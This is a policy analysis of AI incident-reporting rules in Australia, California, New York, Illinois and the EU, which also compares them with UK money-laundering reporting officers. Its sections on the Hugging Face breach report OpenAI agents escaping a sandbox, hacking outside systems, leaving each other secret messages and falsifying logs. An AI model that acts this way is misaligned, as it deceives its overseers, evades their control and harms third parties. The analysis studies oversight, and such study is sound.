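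A separate announcement on the same day went further, proposing that frontier developers operating in Australia be required to notify the government of incidents "rapidly" and that a new regulator be able to impose significant penalties. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft legislation yet, no start date and no threshold for which companies are covered. The length of the reporting period is also undecided, and the government has not said whether it would start when a company suspects an incident or when it confirms one. Albanese said that national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would prescribe a proper way of notifying the government. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

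The treatment of companies that report is also unsettled. The review recommends exploring protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and HeadTopics expects companies that report on time to receive some protection from penalties. But Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement does not mention limits on how officials may use what a company tells them. A developer's lawyers would want those limits before agreeing to send an incomplete report within a few days.

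The government will consider a criminal "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company could be guilty if it did not stop its AI system from causing harm. HeadTopics describes this as a penalty for companies. Neither the announcement, as Piper Alderman summarizes it, nor the recommendation on reporting would require a developer to name an officer who is personally responsible for a late notice.

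## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for frontier AI developers, none of which imposes fines on safety officers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which is so narrow that no break-in by an AI agent has clearly met it.

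### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four types of critical safety incident.

| Type | What has to happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materializes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
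| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour | None, but the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to harm on the scale shown in the table. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

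To meet opponents' concerns, supporters of California's SB 53 had agreed by September 2025 to limit some types of incident to cases that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Earlier drafts were broader and would probably have covered some near misses.

### The Hugging Face breach under the definition

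Nobody was killed or injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. This rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control, which both require death or injury. Nobody has suggested that the damage came close to $1 billion, which rules out catastrophic harm and leaves deception as the only remaining category.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, split the deception type into three elements and found each uncertain. The first is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. When they wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR investigated in August and found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission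 Local. Falsifying the logs that a developer uses to monitor its agents is hard to describe as anything but deception.

The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena consider this requirement arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because OpenAI designed the test to measure how well its models could hack and did not plan for them to deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

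They think the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy, because an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the statute's three routes to catastrophe, though not on a catastrophic scale. The statute also does not specify a baseline for the increase in risk, so a developer that already considered its models dangerous could argue that the breach demonstrated nothing new.

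California officials gave their view before METR published. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In Mission Local's account, neither said which element was missing or addressed the falsified logs. Fischer and Presta concluded at the end of November that no AI breakout had clearly met the threshold in any of the three states.

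Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must know a good deal about an incident before it can tell whether the incident is reportable, even though reports are meant to produce that knowledge. The same problem would weaken personal liability, because if a law punished officers only for knowingly failing to report, almost any officer could claim honest doubt under this definition and cite the state's own officials in support.

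State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was still strong but that more work was needed. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to report the incident. The bill would have covered cases where a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, or where technical controls failed critically, and the incident fits both descriptions. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, and OpenAI could have argued that it did not.

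### Deadlines, confidentiality and fines in California

In California, developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. The legislative committee's synopsis imprecisely describes the period as 15 days from the incident itself. If death or serious injury is imminent, developers must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The statute requires a report to include the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it, so the state cannot tell from the report whether it is late.

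The public cannot obtain these reports through a public records request. The emergency office and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. The Act contains no safe harbour, so a developer that reports late, for example on day 20, gives the state evidence of the delay.

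To fine a large developer for failing to report, the attorney general would have to prove only that it discovered an incident and did not report it in time, not that it was careless or acted in bad faith. The Act's good-faith defence covers misleading statements about risk, not failures to report. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, and the same round of amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million.

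SB 53's low fines fit its purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. The law relies on developers to design and disclose their own safety practices, and on public bodies to check the developers' claims. Singer and colleagues add that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

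### Employees who raise concerns

SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for disclosing a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can make the disclosure to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

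An employee who sues only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal or other retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. The court can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

A safety officer would almost certainly be a covered employee, so California law protects an officer who reports to the attorney general, but it does not penalize one who doesn't report.

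Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The committee analysis confirms that contractors lost their protection. For other employees, the word "illusion" overstates the problem. METR's comparison of the laws explains that California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of SB 53 to the government. The remaining gap is in protection for employees who report dangers that break no law. If the engineer in the invented case worked outside the safety team and warned the attorney general that the agents were dangerous, the engineer's protection could depend on whether the developer had also broken a promise in its safety framework.

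Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel like the one Illinois requires, and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

### What New York and Illinois change

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the rewrite brought the Act closer to California's law but kept a much shorter reporting deadline. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026.

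| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Period starts | On "discovering" the incident | On determining, or reasonably believing, that one occurred (accounts differ) | On learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief |
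| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who is fined | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

All three states allow only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Of the three states, Illinois most clearly defines when the reporting period starts. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that the incident occurred, even if it is still investigating.

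Sources conflict on what triggers the reporting duty in New York. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) and the governor's press release, the reporting period runs from "determining" that an incident occurred. The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes a duty to report whenever developers "reasonably believe" that one has occurred.

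The break-in of 1 March 2027 would not be reportable in any of these states, because the agent hurt nobody and did not deceive its developer. Suppose it had also doctored its logs, the engineer's email of 5 March had mentioned this, and the deception was serious enough to qualify. In Illinois, the first report would probably be due on Monday 8 March. In New York, it would be due on 8 March if reasonable belief is enough, or 25 March if the company must first determine what happened. In California, it would be due on 20 March if "discovering" means suspecting, or 6 April if it means confirming.

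New York's new office is part of the state's financial regulator, can write rules, and is funded by fees on developers. In the first version of the Act, incident reports went to the attorney general and fines were far higher, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). The attorney general still sues for the main violations. The insurance publisher IRMI notes that the Act creates no private right of action, so victims cannot sue under it.

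Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, with no financial interest in the developer. According to METR, the auditor checks whether the developer published and followed its safety framework, not whether its models are safe. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's findings. An audit could reveal a skipped safety test that an incident report would miss because nobody was harmed, though the public might learn of it a year late.

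Illinois also gives employees more protection. SB 315 amends the state's general whistleblower law to bar retaliation against employees who in good faith disclose any violation of the Act. The amendment does not limit who may receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect an employee who goes to the press.

### The people these laws mention

SB 53 does not require a developer to name a safety officer. The developer's framework must describe its "internal governance practices", but a committee would satisfy that requirement. If the framework gives a named officer the power to block a release, and the chief executive releases the model over that officer's objection, the company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but the chief executive cannot.

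New York comes closer to naming people. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state and renew it every two years. According to *New York S 8828*, PolicyRisk's summary of the amending bill, the statement must include three contacts and anyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held developer. The contacts are listed only so that the office can reach them, and it keeps their details confidential. The office can charge the developer, but not the contacts, $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement.

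The New York office decides what information the disclosure statement must contain, so it could perhaps require a developer to name its safety officer without a new law. Its parent department already requires executives at banks and insurers to sign yearly filings on cybersecurity. Making an AI officer personally liable for a false signature would be a bigger step and would probably require legislation.

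In Illinois, the audit report must assess whether the developer has designated senior personnel and given them real authority, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. This partly addresses the objection that safety officers take the blame for decisions they cannot control, since an auditor could document that an officer had no power to stop a release. The report is Illinois's main compliance document, and the lead auditor, who is from outside the company, must sign it to certify it.

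### How the officer clauses disappeared

SB 1047 would have gone much further. It would have required a developer to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors followed its safety protocol. The developer would also have had to submit an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to describe how the signer had verified compliance, including which materials they had reviewed, which would have made it hard for them to claim later that they knew nothing about safety testing.

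Earlier versions of SB 1047 required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, a felony punishable in California by two to four years in prison. Opponents, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse a model. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. He was right about the law, but he gave way in August 2024 and amended the bill to remove all criminal penalties while still requiring an officer's signature.

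Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. His stated objections were that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security; they did not concern the officer clauses. SB 53 left out those clauses, along with the deployment prohibitions, mandatory audits and regulatory board that Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) lists among SB 1047's stronger provisions. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

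The first text of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but it set no penalty for them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending text of 2026, repealed and replaced that whole article. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the safety frameworks that New York and California require as identical. If so, New York lost the requirement to designate senior personnel because it copied California's law, which never had one.

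These clauses would have changed less for safety officers than one might expect from the fight over them. After the perjury amendment, neither state's bill would have exposed a safety officer to prison or a professional ban. But the clauses would have established in advance who was responsible if something went wrong. It remains unclear who was responsible in OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach.

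### Enforcement so far

California has not yet published a count of incident reports. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must produce an anonymized, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employee disclosures. If only a handful of developers have reported, readers may learn little from aggregated figures. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

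No fine under SB 53 appears to have been made public. Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, but he seems to be relying on other laws. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, quotes him on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. The easiest SB 53 violation to prove might be a failure by OpenAI to follow its own framework, since that requires no death, injury or deception.

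In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had declined to support before Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The change would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare one. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act on it.

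Wiener predicted in February that outside audits could return to California under the state's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

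## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face breach. California officials later said the company did not have to report it in their state. The European duty to report comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not formally investigate or fine developers until 2 August 2026, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). A voluntary Code of Practice adds fixed reporting deadlines and requires developers who sign it to assign responsibility for risk to particular people, though none of them faces a fine.

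### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such risk. The provider must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. The article does not set a deadline in days.

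Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single serious injury meets the threshold even if the developer never lost control of the model, so in that respect the threshold is lower than California's. But a break-in that injures nobody and damages no equipment does not obviously fit any of the four categories.

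The Act's definition of a serious incident suits frontier developers badly because legislators wrote it for a different kind of product. The Act distinguishes an AI system, which is set up for some use, from the model inside it. Herbosch (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an essay also on the site of the research institute LawAI, that the original proposal covered only systems with a specific purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators added rules for models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and those rules rely on the old definition.

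If a hospital's AI system misreads a scan, a patient may have been harmed. A frontier model that escapes its test environment may harm no one, but the regulator would still want to know because the next escape could be worse.

### The Code's deadlines

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) replaced "without undue delay" with reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

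| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

For models, the two-day and five-day limits appear only in the Code, although the law firm BCLP describes them as timelines in the Act.

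The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, even without proof that the model caused the harm. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, the two-day limit also covers a disruption that the model "is reasonably suspected to have caused". The other limits also apply when there is reasonable suspicion.

In the invented case, the engineer's email of 5 March probably made the company aware, because it described connections that the test should not have allowed. If the break-in was serious enough to require a report, the first one would be due on 10 March. The company could argue that it had no reasonable suspicion until it confirmed the break-in on 22 March, which would give it until 27 March, but the email makes that a weak argument. The safety officer's decision to keep the email to themselves would not help the company, because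 the duty to report belongs to the company and the engineer already knew.

The first report must cover these points, to the best of the developer's knowledge:

- when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved, and the evidence of its involvement
- what the developer has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

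A root cause analysis can follow later. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that follows the Act closely, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer must also look for incidents by monitoring media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving customers and outsiders a way to report problems.

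Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 does not require the developer to tell the organisation whose server its agent entered. In a European equivalent of the Medicare case, the AI Office could therefore have received a report within five days while the agency running the portal still knew nothing, unless the Office passed the warning on or another law required notice.

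Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, according to *Reporting Timelines (2/10/15 Days)*. But the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for most systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains these deadlines. Meta has not signed. Article 55 still binds it, but without the Code it has no fixed deadline for reporting, and its lawyers could argue with the Commission about what delay is "undue".

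### Responsibility inside the company

The Code also requires signatories to decide who is responsible for systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It divides this responsibility into four tasks and suggests who should handle each.

A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company assesses and reduces the risk. Executives who run research or product development own the risk, which includes managing the response to a serious incident. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and must not also run research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the whole process is adequate and informs the board. Companies can divide the work differently, but the Code presumes that those that follow this pattern comply. Each signatory describes its arrangement in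 the safety framework it gives the AI Office.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee fits the Code's oversight role. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is harder to match to one of the Code's roles. If Jared Kaplan still holds that post, he presumably also directs research, so under the Code's pattern he could own the risk but not monitor it. Anthropic would then need another executive to monitor it, or a reason why its own arrangement works equally well.

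Signatories must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety tests may compete with training for the same chips. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that signatories must also maintain a strong risk culture and protect whistleblowers. These requirements partly answer the objection that safety officers lack power.

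None of this makes the officer personally liable. Under Article 101 the Commission can fine only the provider, and only for intentional or negligent infringements. The safety officer who ignored the email of 5 March could expose the company to a large fine, but only the employer could penalise the officer. When it sets the fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code.

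Edwin Weijdema of the data company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a single fine.

The engineer could bypass the officer and report directly to the AI Office, which runs an anonymous channel for staff and contractors of model developers. The channel covers suspected violations as well as incidents, and has a secure inbox through which the AI Office can ask follow-up questions. The AI Office's general complaints tool is less useful here because it excludes complaints about the duties of model providers and requires complainants to identify themselves.

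### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express).

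The officials must have meant OpenAI's own announcement, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. If their account is right, OpenAI informed the Commission within about two days of detecting the activity, well within the Code's five-day deadline and much sooner than it notified Australia.

Neither side has published what OpenAI wrote. It is unlikely to have explained much so soon, and officials expected more information from the companies. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) summarizes the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writing that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent requests for information.

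The Commission had been sending such requests since the summer. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, which must be too late given Borak's earlier report. Many of the requests concerned copyright and training data. Those sent to the developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models in use. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

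The AI Office has not said publicly what was missing from the voluntary documents. The best clue is what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

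On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe and which models were involved. This suggests that the Commission was worried mainly about the incidents it had not heard about, and perhaps less about the quality of OpenAI's report on Hugging Face.

This was the latest known stage by the end of November, and it may not have amounted to an "investigation". Virkkunen said that requests for information were the usual first step and that the Commission could still open investigations. After the Euronews report, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the legal form of the requests was not public, and that the Commission had neither found an infringement nor imposed a sanction.

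If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, a violation that may be easier to prove than a failure to report an incident on time. But the office has only about 125 staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says that is nowhere near enough, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

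GovAI points out that the reporting rules also do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with each other. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was voluntary.

### Whether OpenAI had to report

OpenAI reported the incident, but on the wording of Article 3(49) alone, it probably had no duty to do so. Of the possible outcomes, Herbosch finds only serious harm to property plausible. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing public points to a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. But in rules about AI systems, "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none when they ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

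The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models support the opposite conclusion. They extend the term to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" and give cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" of the model's parameters as examples. "Related to the model" could be read as covering only attacks on the model. Herbosch argues that a model that exfiltrates itself is the attacker, so the guidelines must also cover attacks by models. The Code is clearer because its five-day limit applies when the model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a serious cybersecurity breach.

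Herbosch finds the Commission's reading compelling because the AI Office needs incident reports to learn about risks that only the developer can see. EU courts interpret a provision in light of its purpose and context as well as its wording. A developer facing a fine would argue that legislators listed four outcomes and the Commission cannot add a fifth through guidelines. Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. OpenAI would be in a more awkward position than Meta because it signed the Code, which lists cyberattacks, but a breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act.

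Even on the Commission's reading, it is unclear how bad a breach must be to count as serious. Herbosch points to the number of agents in the Hugging Face breach, their escape from isolation and the fact that some falsified their transcripts. These facts made the breach alarming, but a developer might not know them within five days.

The other dispute is whether the Act covered the models. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the EU market, and a model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the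 Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the market.

Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament disagree, saying the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Benifei helped write the Act, so his view is some evidence of what legislators meant. But the four also want the EU to fill the gap left by its shelved AI liability rules, and a narrow reading of the Act helps their case.

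Herbosch offers a way to bring the breach within the Act without deciding whether the Act covers internal models. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model on 9 July, two days before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. If Sol's involvement triggered the duty to report, the report also had to describe the internal model, because a report that left out the main attacker would be useless. This argument works for the Hugging Face breach only because a released model was involved, so an attack by internal models alone could still go unreported.

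A near miss is even less likely to be covered. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, recounts that OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox, an isolated test environment, in late May and let the evaluation continue. A report then could have been more useful to the AI Office than one in July, but the escape was not yet a serious incident because it had not harmed outsiders. Herbosch wants the Commission to clarify that developers must report a near miss if it shows a material increase in systemic risk.

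OpenAI's other reporting decisions are hard to reconcile. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry for the programming language Ruby, with hundreds of software packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, although the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company.

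OpenAI did file a report about DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Researchers found that between 11 May and 2 July, more than 3,000 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used the wiki as a message board and made 14,666 edits. Some also tested its security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) says the Commission would not disclose when the report arrived. The DseWiki case is at least plainly European, but agents filling a wiki with notes sounds less like a serious cybersecurity breach than an attempt to steal credentials does.

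Developers have some reason to report when in doubt, since under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is weaker than a safe harbour, because the Commission can still fine them for what the report reveals. Herbosch suggests that the AI Office could promise to treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. As of October, OpenAI had not said whether it reported the Medicare breach to the AI Office.

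## Money-laundering reporting officers in banks

British law requires a named officer in every bank to report even a suspicion of money laundering, and the officer can be imprisoned for failing to do so. This nominated officer, usually called the money laundering reporting officer, receives colleagues' suspicions about customers and decides whether to pass them to the National Crime Agency (NCA). The role is probably the closest existing model for a safety officer with a duty to report, although a bank's officer reports customers, while a safety officer would mostly be reporting their own employer.

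### One suspicious payment

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a building firm pays £40,000 into the account of a café in Leeds that normally takes £3,000 a week. The owner asks the bank to send all of it to Cyprus that afternoon. A clerk in the payments team cannot think why a builder would owe a café so much.

A bank clerk who suspects money laundering must disclose the suspicion as soon as practicable or risk prosecution. Telling the nominated officer is enough, as MyLawyer's *The secondary money laundering offences* explains, though the clerk could also go straight to the authorities. An employee who noticed nothing has a defence if the bank never gave them the required training, but the nominated officer does not have this defence.

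The officer might look through the café's past payments and ask for an invoice. The threshold for suspicion is low. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that people suspect something if they think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true. A payment of £40,000 from a builder with no invoice probably meets that test, though a vague feeling of unease would not.

Sending the money on could also make the bank guilty of laundering, so the officer reports the payment and asks the National Crime Agency (NCA) for consent to make it. If the NCA does not refuse within seven working days, the bank can go ahead. A refusal blocks the payment for up to 31 more days, and a court can extend that. Banks and other businesses made 57,666 of these requests in the year to March 2025, about 7% of all their reports, according to the NCA's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*.

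The National Crime Agency picks out the most sensitive reports for investigators and makes most of the others available to law enforcement bodies through a secure channel. It does not routinely tell people what happened after they filed a report, so the officer may never find out whether the café's owner was a criminal.

### The officer's offence

Under section 331 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, an officer who has received the clerk's warning commits an offence if it gives "reasonable grounds" for suspecting money laundering and the officer does not report it to the NCA as soon as is practicable. The offence applies only if the information also identifies the launderer or the money, or is likely to help find them. An officer who reads the warning and honestly sees nothing wrong can still be guilty if a competent officer would have been suspicious, a standard close to negligence. The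 Gambling Commission warns gambling operators and their nominated officers that the maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine or both.

The Act does not set a deadline in days. The officer's time to report starts when the information arrives, even if the officer puts off a decision. An officer with a "reasonable excuse" for not reporting is not guilty, and the court must consider whether the officer followed Treasury-approved guidance. Under a similar law for AI, the safety officer who did not act on the engineer's email of 5 March could not avoid liability by claiming to have misread it.

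Prosecutors have rarely tested how far these rules reach. Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021) noted that prosecutions under section 330, the matching offence for employees, had been rare. Under new guidance that year, prosecutors could charge someone under that section without enough evidence that anyone had laundered money or planned to. A bank employee could therefore face prison for failing to report a payment that turned out to be innocent, or at least could not be shown to be criminal.

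### Secrecy and protection

When the café's owner asks where her money is, the bank's staff have to be careful what they say. Anyone in the regulated sector who reveals that a report exists commits the offence of tipping off if this is likely to harm an investigation, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. The ban protects the investigation, but it also leaves innocent customers with a frozen payment and no explanation.

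A customer who loses money this way will find it hard to recover any of it. A report that meets the Act's conditions does not breach any duty of confidentiality, and since 2015 the Act has also excluded civil liability for a report made in good faith to obtain consent. Banks had less protection before then. Jayesh Shah, a businessman, sued HSBC for more than $300 million after it delayed his transfers in 2006 and 2007 while it sought consent. The bank won in 2012, but its staff first had to prove in court that they had really been suspicious.

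### A British penalty

Regulators have been more willing than prosecutors to punish reporting officers, though for running poor systems rather than for suppressing a single report. In October 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Steven Smith, the former money laundering reporting officer of Sonali Bank (UK), £17,900 and banned him from holding that post or a compliance oversight post at any regulated firm. The FCA found that he had not set up adequate monitoring, had reassured the board that controls were working when they were not, and had failed to impress on senior managers that his department needed more resources.

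That last finding makes it harder to punish officers fairly, because the managers controlled the budget. The bank paid a £3.25 million fine, and a wider regime covers senior managers' own duties. The ban probably hurt Smith more than his fine did, because it ended the career he was trained for.

Cases opened solely against individuals made up less than 1% of the FCA's new cases in the year to March 2026, according to Mondaq's *FCA* (2026). But the FCA had 218 individuals under investigation at the end of that year, so it evidently prefers to pursue people alongside their firms.

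### The American rule

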